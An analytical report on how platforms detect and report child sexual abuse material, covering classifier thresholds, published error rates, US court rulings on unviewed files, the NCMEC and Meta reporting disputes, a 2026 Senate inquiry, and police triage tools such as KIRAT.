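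TikTok runs a system of this kind for ordinary content moderation. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a light first model that compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and discards 97.5% of the traffic. A language model that can also process images then scores the rest. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos and precision improved by 19%. Computing costs were 1.5% of the cost of running the language model on every video.

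These are the best published numbers for a two-stage system in real use, but they don't cover CSAM, which is probably much rarer than the content this system targets. They are also of little use for estimating recall, because Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 offline test videos from those that had passed the first model. The test therefore could not detect harmful videos that the first model had discarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss some.

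A language model used as a second reader still needs a threshold. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model gives a verdict, a probability and its reasoning, and the operator sets a threshold on the probability to meet a target for precision or recall. The same calculation of flags against review capacity therefore applies.

There is little evidence on how such models compare with people, and it is becoming dated. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested several models on brand safety, or whether a video is suitable to carry advertising. Human reviewers were more accurate, especially in complex cases. Google's Gemini models caught more of the relevant videos, while OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms, so choosing a model partly meant choosing a threshold. Newer models are much stronger and may have closed the gap with human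 reviewers, but they would need to be tested on CSAM before anyone could assume the same for that material.

Platforms can also use two thresholds. Software acts alone on items above the upper one and ignores those below the lower one, and people review only the items in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to choose both thresholds so that the expected review load stays within a fixed limit. This saves time only if the platform is willing to act on files that no one has looked at, and it would have little reason to do that at the precision in the invented example.

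Reviewers can measure what the classifier misses by sampling images that scored just below the strict threshold. The images between the strict and loose thresholds include 200 CSAM images among about 990,000, or one in 5,000, so one reviewer who checked 720 of them a day would find about one a week. Sampling at random from all unflagged images would take far more work. The strict threshold leaves 400 CSAM images among nearly a billion unflagged ones, so a team that checked 10,000 a day would find one about every 250 days.

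Over 250 working days that reviewer would find around 36, enough to estimate the 200 to within about a third. The platform would use one-fifteenth of its review time to learn roughly how much CSAM it was missing by using the strict threshold. The sample would not cover images that score below the loose threshold. There seems to be no published evaluation of this kind of sampling on a real platform, which may help explain why companies say so much more about false alarms than about misses.

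### The error rates that platforms gave the European Commission

EU Regulation 2021/1232 lets companies scan private messages and requires those that do to report their errors. The Commission's November 2025 evaluation covers the reports for 2023 and 2024 from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a French social app popular with teenagers, but the companies measured quite different things.

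| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company divided by what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, by all flagged items (hash matching only) |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored and suspensions reversed, by all items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action, by all such flags (new CSAM and grooming only) |
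| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Suspensions reversed, by complaints about restrictions |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data, according to Microsoft |

None of these figures is the false-positive rate *f* in the formula, because their denominators count flagged items, items acted on or complaints, and omit the innocent items that the software correctly ignored. Nobody could use them to work out how many reviewers a platform would need at a different threshold. The companies also gave no recall figures, so a low error rate might mean that the tool is excellent or that its threshold is so strict that it flags only the most obvious cases.

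Meta's rate counts every user who did not appeal as correctly flagged. Users appealed decisions on about 254,500 items in 2023, and Meta restored 11,600 (4.6%). In 2024 it restored 1,800 of 76,900 (2.3%). People who know they did nothing wrong are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all of Meta's decisions probably lies between the rate in the table and the rate among appeals. For 2023 that range is 0.32% to 4.6%, a 14-fold difference.

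Yubo's figures are the only ones for software that looks for new material and grooming. They give a precision of 80% in 2023 and 87% in 2024, far better than the invented example. A strict threshold could explain this, or grooming could be much more common on Yubo than one case in a million. Yubo also counted a flag as an error whenever moderators took no action, which may include some cases where they were unsure. Google uses classifiers too, but its reported rate covers only hash matching, which is the easier problem.

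Even for hash matching, the published rates are hard to reconcile. The Commission, citing 2019 congressional testimony, puts PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, says that LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA, reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 after matches with known files, and that manual review confirmed CSAM in only 31 cases.

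The answer may depend partly on whether the one in 50 billion rate applies to each image or to each comparison between an image and a listed hash, which the Commission does not specify. If it applies to each image, LinkedIn should practically never see a false match. If it applies to each comparison, a company that checks 12 million images against an assumed list of five million hashes makes 60 trillion comparisons and should expect about 1,200 false matches. A reviewer may also reject a correct match because the listed file should not have been on the list, or because national law treats it differently.

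The Commission reports that the companies did not use its standard reporting form, saying it arrived only near the end of the period, and that many member states sent their figures late or incomplete. It concludes that reviewers confirm the overwhelming majority of flagged material, but that the data are insufficient to settle whether the regulation is proportionate. It adds that nothing indicates the regulation is disproportionate, and credits voluntary scanning with helping to identify thousands of children.

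In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, calls this last step an argument from ignorance. He argues that lawmakers who suspend a fundamental right have to show that doing so is necessary, and that missing evidence cannot count in their favour. His point about the burden of proof is hard to answer. After two rounds of reports, the Commission still cannot connect the scanning with convictions.

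Breyer is less convincing on the error rates. The Commission notes that its figures leave out human review, which means they describe the software alone, before reviewers remove any mistakes. Breyer takes this to mean that the software is even less accurate than the figures suggest. He also puts the "actual error rate" at 50 to 75%, citing the German police and a former EU commissioner, but the German share of reports that are not criminally relevant reflects differences in law as well as software errors.

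Much of the argument depends on what "accuracy" means. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, wrote in 2022 that detection tools had accuracy rates "significantly above 90%". EFF replied that scanning billions of messages at that level would falsely flag millions. If Johansson meant precision, fewer than one flag in ten is wrong, and the number of false flags depends on how many items the tools flag. If she meant the share of all messages classified correctly, even 99% accuracy could mean ten million mistakes per billion messages. The Commission's 2025 evaluation still uses the term loosely, defining accuracy for new CSAM as the avoidance of false positives.

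EFF weakens its case by citing a Facebook study as evidence that scans are inaccurate. In the study, 75% of 150 reported accounts had shared images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage, but a scan is right to flag a real abuse image whatever the sender's intent.

### What the Irish police found

*An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022) gives a rare breakdown of reports by the police who received them, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. In 2020, the Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC and marked 471 of them (11%) as not being child abuse material. The material they would not pursue included children playing on a beach, nudist pictures and adult content.

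The other categories were child abuse material (852), "actionable" (409), IP addresses that police could not follow up (940), "below the threshold" (606), cases in which they could not determine the person's age (506), viral (333) and self-generated (75). The police completed 265 files and counted 51 items as adult content. ICCL asked what several of these labels meant but had received no answer.

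EDRi counted only the 852 as CSAM and concluded that they made up just 20% of the referrals, which is too low. The categories add up to exactly 4,192 if the 409 actionable referrals include the 265 completed files and the 51 adult items fall under another heading, probably the 471. If so, the actionable referrals are separate from the 852, and it is hard to see how police could act on most of them unless they concerned real abuse material or exploitation. Together the two groups make up 30% of the total. An untraceable IP address also has no bearing on whether the picture was illegal.

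The 11% is also a minimum, as ICCL points out. If every referral that was below the threshold or of undetermined age was innocent too, the share of innocent referrals would be 38%. This wide range describes the whole chain of reporting rather than any one classifier. ICCL's question about whether anyone had looked at the material before it reached Ireland was also still unanswered.

The police kept the suspect's email address, screen name and IP address from every referral, even when they had judged the person innocent. Their own data protection unit advised that there might be no legal basis for keeping these details in clear cases of innocence.

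### When the reviewer agrees with the machine

In February 2021 two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, photographed infections on their young sons' genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs, and it must have used a classifier because the pictures were new. The employees who reviewed them did not overrule the software. Google reported both men without telling them, and local police investigated. Kashmir Hill told their story in The New York Times in August 2022.

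The police quickly cleared both fathers. EFF reports that Google still refused to restore the San Francisco father's account after he sent it the police finding that no crime had occurred, and that Google's staff had by then looked through all his family photographs. The accounts held years of email and pictures, and one of the men also lost his phone service. Google now tells users that a reviewer will consider up to two appeals against this kind of suspension.

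Two cases of parents flagged for sending medical photos of their children cannot establish an error rate. Google filed more than 600,000 reports and disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022), and nobody outside the company knows how many other such parents were among them. The cases do show that a reviewer can repeat a classifier's mistake. The photos did show a child's genitals, but neither the software nor the employee could see that they were taken for medical reasons.

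Calculations about review budgets usually ignore the false flags that reviewers wrongly uphold. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, for example, assumes that reviewers always recognise an innocent item. If the invented platform's reviewers wrongly upheld one false flag in 1,000 and recognised every real image, they would report 600 real images and ten innocent ones a day at the strict threshold. At the loose threshold, even with all 1,390 reviewers in place, they would report 800 real images and 1,000 innocent ones a day.

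## Deciding what to report and whether a person looks first

For each kind of flag, a platform has to decide whether to report the file automatically or have a moderator look at it first. An automated report can arrive within minutes, costs almost nothing and spares a moderator from seeing the file. Review takes longer and costs wages, but the moderator can discard false flags, describe the file and record that a person viewed it. In the United States, whether a moderator viewed the file can also determine whether NCMEC and the police may open it without a warrant.

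### One company that did both

Amazon used both methods in 2025. Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, compares uploads with hashes of known CSAM and has people verify the matches. According to Amazon, the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts that year. Amazon's AI division scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and sent 1,098,047 hits to NCMEC without reviewing them first. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate in April that staff later confirmed 4,376 of these hits as CSAM and found that the other 99.6% were false positives.

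Amazon chose an "over-inclusive threshold" on purpose, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. That makes sense for cleaning training data, because losing a harmless picture from a collection of billions hardly matters. It makes much less sense for reporting, where it produced about 250 reports for every real find. Amazon could have removed every hit from the training data and had people check the hits before reporting them. At ten seconds each, the checks would have taken about 3,050 hours, or three people for a year if each can view material for 1,000 hours. Videos would have added to that time.

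The reports were also useless to police, because they gave no location and no suspect. Amazon usually can't name a user account for a picture copied from a public website, but the picture's web address is useful because it lets NCMEC ask the host to take the picture down. In January 2026 Amazon said its scanning could not provide the same detail as its consumer tools. By April it had found addresses for some of the confirmed files and passed them on.

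Amazon has since withdrawn the 1,093,671 false reports. Without them, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would be about 20.3 million, slightly below the 2024 figure instead of above it. The company now has people confirm hits from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the source address, the file and the file name.

### Why companies report when in doubt

American law punishes companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much. Before the REPORT Act of 2024, a company that knowingly and wilfully failed to report faced a fine of up to $150,000, or $300,000 for a repeat offence. The Act raised those limits to $850,000 and $1 million for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 and $850,000 for smaller ones. A separate provision protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make.

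An honest misjudgement by a moderator should not count as a wilful failure to report, which makes a fine less likely. But a company gains nothing by withholding a file its staff are unsure about, because sending it to NCMEC removes the legal risk and leaves the judgement to somebody else.

The platform also bears the cost of human review, while NCMEC and the police get most of the savings. It has to pay moderators, support them and replace those who leave, and each new recruit has to learn a legal test that is hard to apply. Review can also create new obligations, because the duty to report begins when a company has actual knowledge of an apparent offence.

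The law does little to counter this. Shehan (2026), testifying for NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that companies do not have to remove material after reporting it, or make their reports timely, substantive or consistent. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted NCMEC's statement that no legal rule governs what information a report must include.

The REPORT Act also made the decision harder by extending the duty to report to enticement and trafficking. Staff can often judge an image on its own, but enticement usually takes place in a conversation. Someone has to work out whether one person is an adult, whether the other is a child, and what the adult wants. A company that leaves this to software will send many conversations that an officer then has to read from the beginning.

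The Act's longer preservation period clearly helps investigators. Companies must now preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days, so an officer who takes four months to reach a report can still obtain the account data behind it. The rule does not cover the internet provider's customer records, which may be gone by then.

### Who may open a file that nobody has viewed

The Fourth Amendment binds the government but does not stop private companies from inspecting what people upload to their services. If a company opens a file and hands it over, police may look at it too, as long as they go no further than the company did. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after freight company staff had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. For CSAM, courts had to decide whether this limit applies to NCMEC, which is a private charity, and whether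 a company has inspected a file when only its software has matched the file's hash.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the email with all four to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and every attachment. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or at least acts as the government's agent. Neil Gorsuch, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. Congress requires companies to report to NCMEC and lets it handle material that would be a crime for other people to possess. The analyst had therefore carried out a government search, which went further than AOL's because AOL had flagged only one image. The court left open what would have happened if the analyst had opened only that image. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts later found that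 the analyst had acted in good faith.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, addressed the question *Ackerman* had left open. Google's software found that four images attached to an email matched images its employees had previously classified as CSAM. Google reported them without opening them, and NCMEC passed them on unopened. An agent in San Diego then opened all four without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for the email account and Wilson's home.

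The Ninth Circuit ruled that the agent had needed a warrant before opening the images. Google had given him only a general category for them, and by opening them he learned exactly what they showed. A Google employee had once viewed identical pictures, but the court held that this made no difference because nobody at Google had opened Wilson's. The court threw out Wilson's federal conviction. A California state court had upheld the same agent's actions the year before.

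Other appeals courts had already taken the opposite view. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit allowed evidence from a Texas detective who had opened files that Microsoft's PhotoDNA had matched, reasoning that he had merely confirmed what the match already showed. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), holding that a reliable hash match by Google made it virtually certain that the detective would see the same images Google's employees had seen before. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth and required a warrant, but it allowed the evidence because the officer had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

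All of these cases involved hash matches, where a person had at some point viewed a copy of the file. When a classifier flags a new image, the company's staff may never have seen a copy, so the reasoning in Reddick and Miller seems to offer police much less support. The warrant problem is therefore probably worst for new material, which is also more likely to show a child in current danger.

### What one unticked box costs

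The CyberTipline form asks the company whether it viewed the entire contents of each file. If a moderator has looked at a new image and ticked the box, an NCMEC analyst can open the image, see that it is new, label it and search it for clues. In February 2026, NCMEC staff reviewed reported images of an infant and used data embedded in them to find a possible address in Louisiana. Within five hours of the referral, police had identified the child and arrested the offender, according to Shehan.

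If the company has not ticked the box saying that someone there viewed the file, and the file was not publicly available, NCMEC's analysts generally cannot open it. NCMEC's software can presumably still recognise a file that staff have labelled before, but analysts cannot label a new image or search it for clues. NCMEC sends the report to the police based on whatever the company entered in the other fields. In cautious jurisdictions, an officer must then apply for a warrant just to see what the report is about.

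A warrant application has to give a judge good reason to believe that the file is illegal, which is difficult when no one has seen it. The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material*, summarising an earlier Guardian investigation, describes automated reports that often lacked the detail officers needed for a warrant. Getting a warrant could take days or weeks, and evidence could disappear in the meantime.

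Reporting files that no moderator has viewed can take more staff time overall than having a moderator look first. Suppose a moderator needs 30 seconds to view a file and an officer needs three hours to draft a warrant and get it signed. If a platform sends 1,000 unviewed files and police want to open 50 of them, the police spend 150 hours on warrants. Moderators could have viewed all 1,000 in a little over eight hours. On these invented figures, having a moderator look first saves time overall if police would want to open more than one file in 360.

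The Wilson ruling also weakens the main advantage of hash matching, that a single review covers every later copy. Where courts follow Wilson, someone has to view each copy again or obtain a warrant. Viewing every copy of every image and video that companies reported in 2025 would take about 520,000 hours on the earlier assumptions. But the warrant rules matter mainly for American cases, and NCMEC traced only 9% of that year's reports to the United States. If those reports contained a typical mix of files, viewing them all would take around 47,000 hours, or the work of about 47 people across the whole industry, plus a few more for American reports whose origin NCMEC could not determine.

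Companies of this size would need few people for this work, but those people would spend their days looking again at known abuse images. Police also cannot order companies to review images, just as Congress cannot order them to scan. A ticked box on a report shows only that someone looked at the image. Google's reviewers looked at the two fathers' medical photographs and still reported them.

### The dispute over Meta's reports

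In February 2026, officers from ICAC task forces complained that Meta's automated tools were sending them "junk", Katie McQue reported in the Guardian. One of them was testifying in New Mexico's trial of the company. The officers said the volume of these reports had doubled, and that many contained no images or described no crime.

NCMEC supported part of the complaint in a letter to Grassley the following month. Of the nearly 11 million reports Meta sent in 2025, nearly 1.2 million concerned enticement or child sex trafficking. NCMEC found problems with the consistency and quality of the enticement and trafficking reports, and said that police could not pursue many of them. Citing the letter, The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they lacked the information to open a case.

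Meta (2026) responded in May, attributing the surge in enticement reports partly to the REPORT Act and saying it had changed its systems because of complaints from police. The Act does explain some of what the officers described. A report of an adult propositioning a child may consist entirely of messages, so a missing image is not always a fault.

Meta also blamed an error at NCMEC. In September 2025 the two organisations had introduced a new category for sexualised conversations with a child that had no aggravating features. NCMEC was meant to mark these reports as informational instead of sending them directly to the task forces. Meta said it discovered in January 2026 that a coding mistake at NCMEC was sending them to the task forces anyway. Correcting the mistake cut the number of reports without CSAM that reached the task forces by about 45%.

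A cut of that size would almost reverse a doubling, since 100 reports that had grown to 200 would fall to 110. If Meta is right, some of the junk that officers complained about in February came from a fault that was not Meta's and had only just been corrected. But the new category dates only from September 2025, so the mistake cannot explain growth before then. The 45% figure also comes from Meta itself. And both organisations had already agreed that the misrouted reports were low priority, which suggests that the officers' complaints about them were right.

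NCMEC and Meta also disagree about Meta's age classifier, which looks for users who claim to be adults but seem to be children. NCMEC complained that it produced false positives. Meta replied that it had used the classifier for years, and that the problem was that its reports did not explain why the user seemed to be a minor. Judges would not authorise requests for account records without an explanation. Officers also told the company that they had too few people to make welfare checks on so little information.

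In March 2025 Meta rewrote the explanation and began adding users' profile text. It also made sure every report based on text included at least 30 messages, in case the child had mentioned an age. Since December it has marked reports in which only the classifier suggests that the user is a child, so NCMEC can route them differently. These changes seem sensible, because an officer can do little with a model's estimate of age but could put a child's own statement before a judge.

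Meta also conceded that expanding its scanning on Instagram caused a wave of duplicate reports in mid-2025, and that an error in how it bundled files sent investigators violent images unrelated to children. It says it has fixed both and is planning a broader change to further reduce low-priority reports. Its fixes are mostly software improvements.

In Meta's defence, NCMEC has treated high reporting numbers as evidence of investment in detection. Meta also handles urgent cases outside the CyberTipline, and says it answered more than 9,000 emergency requests from US authorities in 2024, taking 67 minutes on average.

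NCMEC also counted 11 times when Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases. An organisation that asks for fewer alerts because its staff are overloaded has to expect that some serious cases will be missed, and a child could die as a result.

### The Senate inquiry

In April 2026, Grassley used NCMEC's letter to open an inquiry into eight companies: Meta, Amazon's AI division, TikTok, Snapchat, Discord, X.AI, Grindr and Roblox. Together they had sent 81% of the previous year's reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

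NCMEC accused some companies of reporting too much. TikTok routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child exploitation, including videos of adults and of clothed children. When NCMEC raised this, TikTok reportedly replied that it had other priorities and could not say when it would fix the problem. Discord also reported adult pornography and gore, and often left out the account or location of the people in the chats it reported.

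Other companies reported relevant material but left out what police needed. Police judged more than 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable. They may be more likely to comment on reports that annoy them, so the share among all Snapchat reports could be lower. Roblox often failed to identify which person in a chat was the child. At Grindr, a dating app for adults, the share of reports with any location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. Even among reports that Grindr marked as high priority, 93% had no location.

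NCMEC also names the firms that sent at least 100 reports in a year and left out the location in at least half of them. The Senate committee published the following version of the 2025 list.

| Company | Reports | Share with a usable location |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 0% |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% |
| Invoke AI | 2,838 | 0% |
| Streamable | 1,596 | 39% |
| Lightspeed Systems | 1,549 | 0% |
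| Box | 1,131 | 12% |
| Redgifs.com | 1,042 | 0% |
| Internet Archive | 820 | 17% |
| Zoom | 768 | 45% |

NCMEC's website lists 12 firms. It omits the Internet Archive and adds X.AI, Character Technologies, Padlet and Wizz App, perhaps because it uses a slightly different test. Apart from Amazon and Grindr, the firms in the table sent fewer than 10,000 reports in total, so correcting their forms would save police little time.

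Across the industry, more than 10% of reports in 2025 had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place, about the same as in 2024. If the share was close to 10%, Amazon's AI division accounted for about half of it, and the share among all other companies was closer to 5%. Most of Meta's and TikTok's reports evidently included a location, but they didn't give officers a reason to investigate.

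In August, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). TikTok had greatly reduced its irrelevant reports. X.AI had resubmitted its earlier reports with more complete user and location data. Grindr had resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for about 54,000 more. Together, these would make up more than half of its 2025 reports. But location data corrected a year late may be too old to trace.

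Grassley's office credits the inquiry for these changes, and NCMEC agrees that they followed his outreach. But NCMEC had already seen significant improvement from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in the first months of 2026, and Meta had made several of its changes in 2025. The August summary mostly lists new procedures and does not give the share of reports that police can now use, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

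### What a usable report contains

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* summarises the companies' replies to Grassley, which show what they had been leaving out of their reports. The table lists those items along with the fields that matter for the warrant rules.

| What the company supplies | What it saves the next reader | Companies that recently added or improved it |
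|---|---|---|
| Whether a person viewed the whole file, and whether it was public | A warrant to open it; lets NCMEC label it | |
| The file itself, in its original format | Guessing what the report concerns; embedded data may show where someone took a picture | Amazon, Grindr |
| Name, email, phone number and user ID | A request to the platform for basic details; lets NCMEC link reports about the same person | X.AI, Roblox |
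| IP address, exact time and port number | Subpoenas that cannot single out one customer | Meta, Snapchat, Discord, Grindr, Roblox |
| Coordinates or estimated location | Several rounds of inquiry to find the right police force | Meta, Snapchat, Grindr |
| Device identifier | Working out whether two accounts belong to one person | Meta, Grindr |
| Type of incident, with tags such as sextortion | Reading the whole report to learn how serious it is | Meta, Snapchat, Roblox |
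| Surrounding messages, including any mention of age | Going back to the platform for evidence that the user knew the other person was a child | Meta, Snapchat |
| Which account belongs to the child | Working out whom to protect and whom to investigate | Roblox |
| Web address of the source | A search for the page that NCMEC wants taken down | Amazon |

The port number matters because internet providers often put many customers behind one IP address. If an officer has only the IP address, the provider may be unable to say which customer uploaded the file. The port and the exact time can narrow it down to one customer. Meta now gives all times in Coordinated Universal Time because an officer who mistakes the time zone may identify the wrong household.

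Companies can also save readers time by sending fewer, fuller reports. Souras, testifying for NCMEC, told a House committee that Meta was the only company bundling its reports of viral images. Discord has since decided to combine its reports into 12-hour batches.

A field on the report form saves time only if everyone fills it in the same way and software can read it. Meta moved its device identifiers into standard fields after task forces asked for them, which makes reports easier to compare. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form's "Generative AI" checkbox still has no fixed meaning. Amazon ticked it for pictures found in training data, but another company might tick it because a user had tried to generate an image. An officer who sees only the tick cannot tell which happened.

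## Sorting the queue by urgency

Even complete reports wait in a queue. Triage means deciding which reports to handle first, which to leave until later and which to drop. Several organisations may triage the same upload. The platform can mark its report as urgent, NCMEC can escalate it or grade it as informational, a national police centre can hold it back, and the local unit chooses which of the remaining cases to open.

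### What reviewers look for

Reviewers usually look at new imagery before known imagery. A child in a previously unseen picture may still be living with the abuser, whereas police may have identified the child in an old series decades ago. The Dutch police look for new files that show clear signs of abuse or were produced recently, according to INHOPE's *Combatting Cybercrime using AviaTor*. NCMEC's analysts label files that involve violence or very young children to help officers find them. Messages can matter more than pictures, because an adult may mention living with a child or arranging to meet one. NCMEC counted more than 800 reports in 2025 in which an offender had travelled to meet a child.

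Police then add what they know about the suspect. Many of Grossman and colleagues' interviewees gave priority to suspects whose names they recognised, such as a registered sex offender, a teacher or a firefighter. One NGO employee suggested that suspects unknown to the police should perhaps come first, because nobody knows what risk they pose.

| Signal | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
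| New image or video | NCMEC, by comparing it with files its staff have labelled | A slightly altered copy of an old file can look new |
| Very young child, or violence | Anyone who may lawfully open the file | Warrant rules keep many files closed, so they carry no label |
| Messages that suggest access to a child | The platform, and later NCMEC or the police | Some platforms attach chats as unviewed files, which may need a warrant |
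| Suspect's record or job | Police | The report may give a false name, and many offenders have no record |
| Several reports about one person | NCMEC and police | In early 2024 NCMEC's software linked only identical details, so one changed digit in a username hid the link |

### Escalations and grades at NCMEC

NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to police in 2025 because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. It finds these reports through alerts from companies, its own automated alerts, and staff who read the chats and files. The escalated reports averaged about 145 a day and made up about one in 400 of the 21.3 million NCMEC received. In 2023 it escalated 63,892, or about one in 570. The share has risen mainly because companies now bundle viral images into fewer reports.

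NCMEC's two grades, referral and informational, do little to order the queue below the escalated reports. In 2025 it referred more than 18.8 million reports to police and marked more than 4.5 million as informational, so about four in five of these reports were referrals. There were some 350 referrals for every escalated report. In 2022 NCMEC described only 49% of reports as actionable. Bundling probably explains much of the change, since many of the informational reports used to be about viral images.

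NCMEC does not explain why its totals for the two grades add up to more than the number of reports it received, but Grossman and colleagues describe two practices that could explain this. NCMEC sometimes makes one report available to several agencies, for instance when the offender and the child live in different places. It had also begun to grade reports according to what each police force wanted, so one task force could receive a report as a referral while another received a similar one as informational. If NCMEC counts a report once for each agency, the totals would exceed the number of reports.

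Officers told Grossman and colleagues that they set aside other work for a report marked high priority, and that platforms use the label too freely. Their main example was financial sextortion, in which someone tricks a child into sending a nude picture and then demands money. The offender is often in West Africa, beyond the officers' reach. Some officers suspected platforms of marking these reports high priority to shift the blame if the child came to harm.

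NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have killed themselves after financial sextortion. A child being extorted may need a visit that day even if nobody can arrest the offender, and a single priority label does not show an officer whether the urgent need is to protect the child or to make an arrest. NCMEC received an average of 137 financial sextortion reports a day in 2025. If it had escalated all of them, they would have made up almost all its escalations.

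### Two reports that look the same

The central finding of the Stanford study *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) is that reports are difficult to tell apart. The study gives the example of a detective with two reports, each about a person who posted one abuse image. Both images are decades old, and the children in them are now adults who have had help. Most reports like these lead nowhere, but occasionally the person is abusing a child and has hidden it well, apart from one careless upload. The detective cannot tell from either report whether this is the case.

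The study's evidence for this comes from semi-structured interviews with 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff and eight people with experience in US law enforcement, five of them at task forces. The researchers interviewed many people more than once and asked organisations to respond to complaints about them. They also watched an NCMEC analyst process live reports.

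The officers' accounts of triage agree with each other. One described it as more art than science, and an NGO employee said of police that "they hold their finger up in the air to feel the wind". An officer said that many big cases in his unit had come from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. Interviews like these can show how officers choose and why they find it hard, but not how many low-ranked reports conceal abuse, and the American police view rests on only a few officers.

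A former officer recalled routinely investigating single-image reports when there were fewer of them, and catching sophisticated offenders who had slipped up once. Most units no longer have time for that. Another officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led police to rescue a child or contact one who was being extorted. His estimate counts only what police found in the reports they followed up.

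*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes what changed in the 100 days after the study appeared in April 2024. The REPORT Act lengthened the preservation period and eased the fear of liability that had made cloud companies unwilling to work with NCMEC. This matters for triage because cloud services would make it easier to run image classifiers and face matching across millions of files. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, began offering a free guide to reporting for companies that could not afford its $10,000 membership.

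In 2025 and 2026 the companies provided better location data and fuller chat extracts, which should also help officers sort reports. Pfefferkorn also wanted police to work with outside researchers to publish how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecution. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether officers choose reports better now than they did in 2024.

### KIRAT and the evidence for it

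British police rank suspects with the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT), which Kent Police developed with the University of Liverpool. They use it to identify which men suspected of possessing or sharing abuse images are most likely to have committed a contact offence, meaning the sexual abuse of a child in person. An officer works through a decision tree that covers previous convictions, access to children, and behaviour online and offline. The suspect is then assigned one of four risk levels, each with a recommended deadline for police action: 24 hours for very high risk, seven days for high, 14 for medium and 30 for low.

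Long, Alison and colleagues (2016), in *KIRAT*, tested the second version of the tool on 374 police files from 11 UK forces. All the people in the files had convictions for image offences between 2001 and 2013. Of these, 170 also had convictions for, or allegations of, contact offences, and 204 did not. The researchers coded 166 variables and kept the 17 that best separated the two groups. KIRAT placed 97.6% of the first group in the high or very high levels, and 62.3% of the second in the medium or low levels. It therefore missed about four of the 170 and overrated about 77 of the 204.

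A tool like this should miss very few abusers, but as a result it also ranks many other suspects as urgent. Nearly half the people in the sample had a known contact offence, and the share among real suspects may be much lower. *Prioritizing Indecent Image Offenders* (Giles and Alison, 2021) cites research in which about one in eight image offenders had a contact offence in official records, and about one in two reported one themselves. If police assessed 1,000 suspects, of whom one in eight had abused a child, KIRAT at its 2016 rates would place 122 of the 125 abusers in the top two levels, along with about 330 of the other 875 suspects. About 27% of these roughly 450 urgent cases would involve an abuser.

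Giles and Alison report that a version with nine features did better, correctly identifying at least 95% of higher-risk offenders with false positives below 20%. At those rates, the top two levels would contain fewer than 300 of the 1,000.

KIRAT's success may be partly circular, because the 2016 study used past contact offences to help define who counted as higher risk, and the tool also takes previous convictions into account. Rhodes (2023), in *An Evidence-based Approach to Prioritising Indecent Images of Children Offenders*, tested this on 1,148 male offenders in 12 countries. With the two items on past contact offending removed, the tool still distinguished the groups to a statistically significant degree. This shows that the other items are informative, but the tool could still place many abusers in the lower risk levels.

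The "lower risk" group also contains only people with no known contact offence. Because self-reports reveal more abuse than official records, some of them had probably abused a child without being caught. If so, some of KIRAT's apparent false alarms were correct. The evidence also comes largely from the university that helped to develop the tool, so an independent test would be more useful than another internal one.

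Rhodes also evaluated the online training and found that practitioners identified risk factors no more accurately after it than before. However, they had done well from the start and most had already used KIRAT, so the result is weak evidence of how a new recruit would perform without guidance.

### The CPORT scale

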